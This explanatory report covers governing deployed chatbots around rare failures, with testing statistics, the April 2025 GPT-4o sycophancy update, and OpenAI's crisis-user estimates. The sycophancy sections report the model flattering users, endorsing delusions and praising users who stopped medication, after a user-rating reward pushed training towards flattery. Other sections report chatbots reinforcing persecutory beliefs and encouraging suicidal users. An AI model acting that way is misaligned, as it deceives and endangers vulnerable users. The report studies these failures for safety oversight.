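# Governing deployed AI systems around rare but foreseeable failures

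## Why rare failures matter at scale, and three ways to manage them

A deployed AI system is one that the public already uses. The best known are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce plausible replies to what users write. People use them for homework, computer code and letters, as well as for company, medical questions and help in a crisis. Most of these conversations do no harm, but a small share go wrong, and a few of those go gravely wrong, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or agrees with a delusion. Governing deployed systems means deciding who watches for such failures, who must be told about them, and what a developer must do before and after release to keep them rare.

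### Exposure and failure rate

The number of failures to expect depends on two quantities. Exposure is the number of conversations or users in which a given failure could occur. The failure rate is the share of those in which it does occur. Multiplying them gives the expected count:

expected failures = exposure × failure rate

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. It will produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one is about 63% on any single day, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, and more than 99.9% over a week. ChatGPT reportedly handles more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to *Chatbots and delusions*, an article on the psychiatric risks of chatbots. At the same failure rate, that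 would mean 2,500 harmful outputs a day.

Some measured rates are well above one in a million. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated 0.076% of these conversations as having severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The rating covers what a conversation could do to a user's beliefs. A smaller share, 0.048%, showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

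Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small, freely available models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures do not carry over to large commercial chatbots or to users in distress, but the same mechanism applies there, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next ten thousand will be safe.

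### The rule of three

If a tester runs n conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Let each conversation fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

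(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent tests show no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons and credited it to the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The limit is the highest rate that fits the data, and the true rate may be much lower. Smaller series have higher limits because they include fewer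 patients, which doesn't mean the operations were more dangerous.

The table applies the rule to a chatbot that has a million crisis conversations a week. That is about the right order of magnitude for ChatGPT, based on the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week that the tests cannot rule out |
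|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A system that passes 10,000 tests in a row could therefore still fail 300 times a week. To show that its failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, and safer cars would need to drive even farther.

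The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Broadwater (2026) warns in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that repeated answers from one model may be correlated, which would make the calculated limits too optimistic. The second condition is harder to meet. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests on question templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Where a model made no errors on a template, the upper limit on its failure rate was about 5 in a million. Where models did fail, the errors clustered heavily at a few values, so a tester who left those values out could have seen no errors and drawn the wrong conclusion. Crisis conversations vary in many more ways than these templates, and a computer cannot mark them against an answer key.

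OpenAI picks test conversations because they are likely to go wrong, and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing two models, but it does not give the failure rate needed for the multiplication above.

Angell and colleagues use a statistical shortcut to estimate how likely rare failures are. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, where failures are common, and reweight them by how likely the original model was to give the same answers. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But each estimate applies to only one wording of one request, and they found that innocent rewording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

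### What makes a failure foreseeable

A failure is foreseeable if the developer could have predicted that kind of failure, even without knowing when it would happen or to whom. Many chatbot failures easily meet this definition. For example, OpenAI writes that mental health symptoms and emotional distress are "universally present in human societies", so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have users in crisis.

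Outsiders named several of the dangers early. More than two years before ChatGPT came out, Luxton (2020), in *Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health*, described a person telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and immediate plans to die. Luxton advised developers to build in automatic monitoring, crisis-line information and, in some cases, human review, and doubted that chatbots suited people with significant psychotic symptoms. In August 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility that chatbots could trigger or sustain delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Chatbots and delusions* describes this as speculation that later evidence has substantiated. The research remains thin. Of the seven articles on the subject in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), six are conceptual and one is a test with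 simulated users. But developers have reason to look for a harm even without proof of how often it occurs.

Dangerous medical advice has a similar history. *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* (2020) reports that eight voice assistants, including Siri and Alexa, responded appropriately to only 41% of safety-critical prompts. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite case reports in which newer systems encouraged users to taper psychiatric medication abruptly, which can cause withdrawal or relapse. Eating disorders also belong on the list, because a strict diet plan that is harmless to most people who ask for one may be dangerous to a user who is already starving. So do disclosures of plans to hurt someone else, which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) treats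 alongside suicide and self-harm.

An unknown fault is a kind of failure that nobody has yet described. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that connecting an AI system to other tools can extend its capabilities in unpredictable ways. Developers cannot write tests for faults they have not imagined, so they can only watch for anything odd.

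Deliberate misuse is a different problem because the user is trying to obtain a harmful output and will adapt to each new defence. A failure rate measured on last month's users is therefore a poor guide to next month's. A suicidal or delusional user is usually not trying to get around a defence. Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations with malicious users because a chatbot ought not to serve those users' aims. Planned violence is foreseeable and is often also deliberate misuse.

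### Three methods from other industries

Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of safety data about a product after it goes on sale. It is best established in medicine, where trials can be too small to rule out rare harms. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and millions of people may take the drug later. Stein and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration combines monitoring of whole populations with the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning to the label or, in the extreme case, remove the drug from the market. Surveillance helps regulators learn how often harm occurs in ordinary use and whether any of it is new. Liu and Liu want something similar for chatbots that give health advice.

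Incident reporting collects accounts of incidents, in which a system's use led to harm, and near misses, in which it could have but did not. Its purpose is to find out what went wrong in each case and how to stop it from happening again. Aviation is the usual model. According to Stein and colleagues, monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. They add that reporting in health care works best when standard corrective action follows. Reports are a poor guide to how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many similar ones went unreported.

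A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method grew up in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators have to persuade a regulator before they may run a plant. For a chatbot, the argument might have to include a tolerable failure rate in crisis conversations, and its author would then need the three million tests to show that the chatbot meets it.

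### Where chatbots strain all three

Chatbots change within months, sometimes under the same name, whereas a drug on sale for ten years is still the same molecule. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard for desired behaviour 27% of the time, and the October version met it 92% of the time. This change was an improvement, but tests that find no failures in one version are weak evidence about the next. Incident counts that span both versions combine two different products, and a safety case written in August would have needed rewriting in the autumn. By May 2026, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant.

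Harm can also build up over many messages. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which the chatbot endorsed users' beliefs about surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while the beliefs grew steadily more elaborate. OpenAI has conceded that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", as quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Tests that use only single messages miss failures that develop this way. It is also unclear whether to measure exposure by message or by user, and the same harm may be much less rare per user. A person filing an incident report may have no single moment to point to. Some warning signs appear only across separate conversations. In 2026 OpenAI introduced short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next, and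 reported better results on its internal tests.

Finally, the developer holds nearly all the data. Doctors see patients who fall ill on a drug, and investigators can recover the wreckage of an aircraft, but the record of a chatbot conversation usually sits in the user's account and on a company's servers. Stein and colleagues note that outside researchers mostly have to rely on public sources, and that privacy and commercial secrecy make it hard to share more. Sharma and colleagues could analyse 1.5 million conversations because the team included Anthropic staff. (Models that anyone can download and run are an exception, and their records may not be held in one place by anyone.) The developer's data is also incomplete, because it can read what the chatbot wrote but seldom learns what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual harm to users' judgement a likely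 lower bound, since people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

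## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault found after release

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' good. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

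OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to the post-mortem engineers write after an outage.

### How user ratings entered the reward

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks. For an update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it.

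The training has two stages. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

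The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer even when it is worse.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are:

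honest answer = 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering answer = 0.5 + 0.9w

The honest answer earns the higher reward when w is below 0.6. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal has not changed. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but its explanation has the same form: the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

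### What OpenAI knew before release

The offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model before any user sees it, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Four employees told the New York Times, in an investigation that ran in the Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on users. Users clearly preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

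Experts inside the company also tried the model by talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about the change in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that managers went ahead because they put engagement first. OpenAI says it trusted the positive signals from users over the subjective doubts of a few testers, which it now considers the wrong call.

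### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. Over the weekend, users posted examples of worse behaviour. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". The chatbot also praised users who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. These examples show that the model could respond this way, but they are single conversations that users chose to share, so they can't be used to estimate how often it did.

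OpenAI was also watching early usage and internal signals, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days, and the first partial remedy came after three.

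Five days is fast compared with a drug recall, but many users were exposed in that time. The rollback may not have removed the problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder.

### Which steps failed

The most basic gap was that OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. The failure was foreseeable. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the release process. Although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, not with people who ask for an honest opinion and receive flattery.

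The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model that has learned to please its raters will probably do well when similar raters judge it, so the good result was not independent evidence that the training had worked. The measures were also averages, which can rise even as the worst outcomes become more common, for example if most users enjoy a warmer chatbot but it encourages a few to stop taking their medication.

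In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only if the results are acceptable. One per cent of 500 million weekly users is five million people, so a failure that affects one user in a million would occur about five times. But the developer has to be looking for the failure. OpenAI's trial did not measure sycophancy in enough detail to catch it, so more users would not have helped. The public rollout then went from its first users to everyone in about a day, which left little time to notice anything the trial had missed. Deployment simulation, in which a developer reruns past conversations with the new model before release, might have caught the fault.

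The last failure was one of judgement. The vibe check did pick something up, but OpenAI had no rule for what to do when experts' impressions conflicted with the numbers. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy. He also asks what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback fixed the model.

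### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

On 2 May OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline tests and A/B tests
- give more weight to expert testers
- in some cases, let volunteers try a new version in an "alpha" phase before launch
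- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first account had also promised a choice of default personalities and broader public input into how ChatGPT behaves.

OpenAI has kept several of its visible promises. Users can now choose a base style and adjust the chatbot's warmth, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes to the Model Spec in September 2025 that drew on public input. In October, OpenAI revised the Model Spec again, instructing models to acknowledge the feelings of a user with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing those beliefs.

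OpenAI's release notes have been less consistent about known limitations. The note for the April update described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but mentioned no drawbacks. In June 2025, a note on ChatGPT's voice mode listed known limitations, including unintended sounds resembling advertisements. But the notes for four updates to the default models between February and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style and list no known behavioural limitations.

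It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept the promises that matter most. The release notes up to June 2026 mention neither an alpha phase nor a sycophancy test. OpenAI describes its safety testing for major models in separate documents, so it may still have run both.

The notes do show one quick rollback, in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A less serious mistake lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened the time that one setting of GPT-5.2 spent reasoning, and it didn't restore the old level until 4 February.

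After the April update, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. OpenAI brought it back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). For a service with 500 million users, that would be half a million people. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that developers could still build products on it after that date.

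### How medical-device regulators handle planned changes

Makers of medical devices that use AI also want to update them often. Under US law, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress added an optional route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in advance, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker may then make those changes without applying again.

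FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, a reissue of a December 2024 edition. Both editions divide the plan into three parts, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms for the later one:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria that the maker fixes beforehand. If a change fails them and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record this and leave the change out.
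3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker retrains the software, makes it 20% faster and shows that its performance is statistically equivalent to the original, so the new version can be released without a new application. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the maker has to apply again, because the plan did not include that change.

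The 2024 edition does not require these plans to cover rollback. It only includes criteria or a plan for returning to a previous version among the questions for makers to consider. Makers should, however, monitor adverse events after each update. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device.

### Applying a plan to the April update

If OpenAI had needed such a plan for GPT-4o, it would first have had to list the new reward signal, the memory changes and the fresher data as separate modifications, and say what each should improve. OpenAI's stated goal for the update, a personality that felt "more intuitive and effective", would have been too vague to test.

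Next, OpenAI would have had to set acceptance criteria. One could be that the model endorses a user's decision to stop prescribed medication in fewer than one in 1,000 relevant conversations. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The developers could not train on the test conversations, or the model might learn to pass the test without becoming less sycophantic elsewhere.

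The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Comparing with the original could have mattered a great deal for GPT-4o. If the March version was already sycophantic, a comparison with March alone would have understated the problem, and five updates could each have passed while making the model slightly worse.

The impact assessment comes closest to addressing OpenAI's diagnosis that changes that each looked beneficial did harm in combination. But OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so a cumulative assessment would have helped only if it had covered sycophancy.

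A failed criterion would have stopped the release, however much users liked the new version. OpenAI could also have set a rollback trigger in advance, such as a specified rise in sycophantic answers in a daily sample of conversations. If it had then released the update despite the failed criterion, it would have had less to debate over the weekend.

### Where the fit is poor

The FDA has no general power to demand such a plan for ChatGPT. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general-purpose product. Even among products that do count, there is no precedent for a chatbot therapist. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. (Chatbot safety laws raise a separate question,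 when a changed chatbot counts as "substantially modified".)

Changes to a chatbot are also hard to specify. Engineers can retrain a cancer detector to work faster and check its accuracy against known diagnoses. But when they retrain a language model to be warmer, its answers on medication, money or religion may shift too, and experts may disagree about which answers are sycophantic. Gioia Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, asked the agency's advisory committee how specific the modifications can be, given the nature of the technology. The law firm Venable (2025) reports that one committee member said there is not yet full agreement on the specific risks of such devices, and that regulators need to define and quantify these risks before makers can show they have reduced them.

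A change control plan covers changes the maker decides to make, within a fixed intended use. ChatGPT's use changed without any such decision. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to ask the chatbot for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. An unchanged GPT-4o would have become riskier over that year because more people were relying on it for such advice, and there would have been no update to trigger new tests.

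## OpenAI's October 2025 figures: counting users in crisis

On 27 October 2025, six months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. These estimates are the best public measure of exposure to three kinds of foreseeable failure, but the failure rate is still missing.

### The estimates

The exact wording matters, because news reports tended to drop the qualifications. OpenAI estimated that:

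- about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania"
- about 0.15% of users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, whether stated or only implied, appear in 0.05% of messages
- about 0.15% of users, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT".

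More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, as calculated in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025). By September 2026, weekly users had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of the table is an extrapolation to one billion users, which assumes that the shares have not changed since October 2025, although both the users and the chatbot have.

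| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Adding up the rows would count some users twice because they show more than one kind of sign. At 800 million users, the total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they do not overlap. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions" of people whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, which is correct only if few people belong to both groups.

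The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because a person who shows signs in one message out of 200 still counts as a whole user. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, so a user who only hints at suicidal thoughts adds to the share of messages but not to the 1.2 million.

The weekly figures also don't give a yearly total. That total would be 1.2 million if the same people were in crisis every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week.

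### How OpenAI made them

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used a flagging system to find matching conversations in real traffic. The company described the results as an initial analysis that "may change materially" as its methods improve. The announcement includes no sample size, margin of error or measured accuracy for the flagging system.

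It does include a figure for how often clinicians agreed with each other. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each marked half of the responses as undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered. With 74% agreement and 50% expected by chance, it is

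(0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48

on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the clinicians marked most responses the same way, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower. OpenAI itself calls the agreement "fair".

However, the clinicians were judging the chatbot's responses. Their agreement is relevant to OpenAI's claims that the responses improved, but it does not show whether clinicians would agree on which users were in crisis, and the estimates in the table depend on that.

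Other counts vary with the definition used. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which 0.21% met a strict definition of mental health use, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes advice and companionship, and a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. A law or safety test that refers to "mental health conversations" could therefore cover very different numbers of people.

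### Why most flags can be wrong

Loosening a classifier for rare cases raises its recall, the share of true cases it catches, but usually lowers its precision, the share of its flags that are right. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

Suppose that 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, really are showing signs of suicidal planning. A classifier that catches 90% of them flags 1,350. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, it adds about 999 false flags, and its precision is

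1,350 / (1,350 + 999) ≈ 57%

If it wrongly flags 1% of the others, there are 9,985 false flags and the precision drops to

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

With 800 million users, the first classifier would produce about 1.9 million flags a week, of which about 800,000 would be wrong. The second would produce about 9 million, of which 8 million would be wrong. Each would miss 120,000 people. How much the false flags matter depends on what the company does with them. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, but calling that person's parents or the police could do real damage.

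The same arithmetic affects the estimates themselves. The share of users that a classifier flags includes false positives and leaves out the cases it misses, so it has to be corrected:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If OpenAI's 0.15% were the uncorrected share of users flagged by the better of the two classifiers, the true prevalence would be

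(0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.056%

or about 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the classifier made no false flags but caught only half of the true cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it did not explain this in the announcement. It did warn that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on the numbers when the cases are this rare.

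### What the compliance scores measured

Alongside the estimates, OpenAI published evidence that ChatGPT had improved at handling these conversations. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model's versions from 15 August and 3 October 2025. For each of the three areas, OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader measured how often the model's responses complied with the desired behaviour. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the model fell short in real traffic. The table shows both kinds of evidence, with the reduction in failures on the test calculated from the scores.

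| Area | Compliant in August | Compliant in October | Fall in non-compliant responses, test | Fall in non-compliant responses, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The test's error rate can't be applied to all users, because the test conversations are deliberately hard. For example, 9% of responses about suicide fall short on the test, and 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, but this doesn't mean that 108,000 people a week get a bad response. The last two columns show that improvements on the test can also differ from improvements in real traffic. For psychosis and mania, non-compliant responses fell by 89% on the test but by only 65% in traffic.

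Calculating the number of failures correctly requires the failure rate in real traffic, but OpenAI published only the percentage by which that rate fell. The 65% fall could have been from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant response, there would be 42,000 failures a week in the first case and 420 in the second. These would be failures to meet OpenAI's standard, which combines several safety conditions, so a response could fail without endangering anyone.

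The clinicians also found an improvement, though a smaller one than the automated scores showed. They compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% fewer undesired responses on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI also tested long conversations, a known weak point, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable.

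### Whether ChatGPT made a difference

None of these figures shows whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or eased anyone's crisis. The 1.2 million could include people whose despair it deepened, people it prompted to call a friend, and people it did not affect. Deaths among users cannot show this either unless they are compared with the number expected by chance.

There is good reason to think that distress often comes before chatbot use. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI turned to it for help. A popular chatbot would therefore have many users in crisis even if it had never harmed anyone. But it could still make a distressed person worse, so this evidence doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless.

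Studies that link a person's use to their symptoms get somewhat closer to an answer. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), mental health conversations made up 5.7% of the total for participants with higher scores on a depression questionnaire, against 3.1% for those with lower scores. The higher-scoring participants also used ChatGPT more late at night. The comparison cannot show whether depression leads people to use the chatbot this way or whether this kind of use deepens depression. Differences in ChatGPT's responses seemed to come from the subject of the conversation, with no sign that it generally treated the more depressed users differently.

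Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. These findings are also correlational. The sample is too small to reveal much about rare crises, since at a prevalence of 0.15%, about three of these users would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

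### Teenagers' use and the missing alerts

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Two per cent of every million teenage users is 20,000 people. The average is reassuring about typical use but is a poor guide to the few teenagers most at risk.

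OpenAI also said that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in almost half of the conversations where they saw a reminder to take a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but to judge that, we would need to know how many teenagers stop at the same point without a reminder.

The charity Common Sense Media published tests of the same product on the same day. ChatGPT's teen mode, introduced in August 2026, is supposed to alert parents with linked accounts when their child's conversation suggests danger. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. If there were 13 accounts, the true alert rate for such accounts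 would be below about 21% with 95% confidence, using the calculation behind the rule of three.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. It said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take several hours, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none of them produced a timely alert. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts. OpenAI's explanation would explain the missing alerts on accounts linked for a few minutes, but not on the others.

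OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing its alert system's recall and usual delay. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists both as unknown, along with how many families have linked their accounts and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age.

### Measuring the chatbot's behaviour

A company can also monitor what its chatbot writes, instead of trying to infer the user's state of mind. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors developed at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it encourages attachment by appealing to its own needs, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises unconditional agreement,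 or helps the user invade someone else's privacy.

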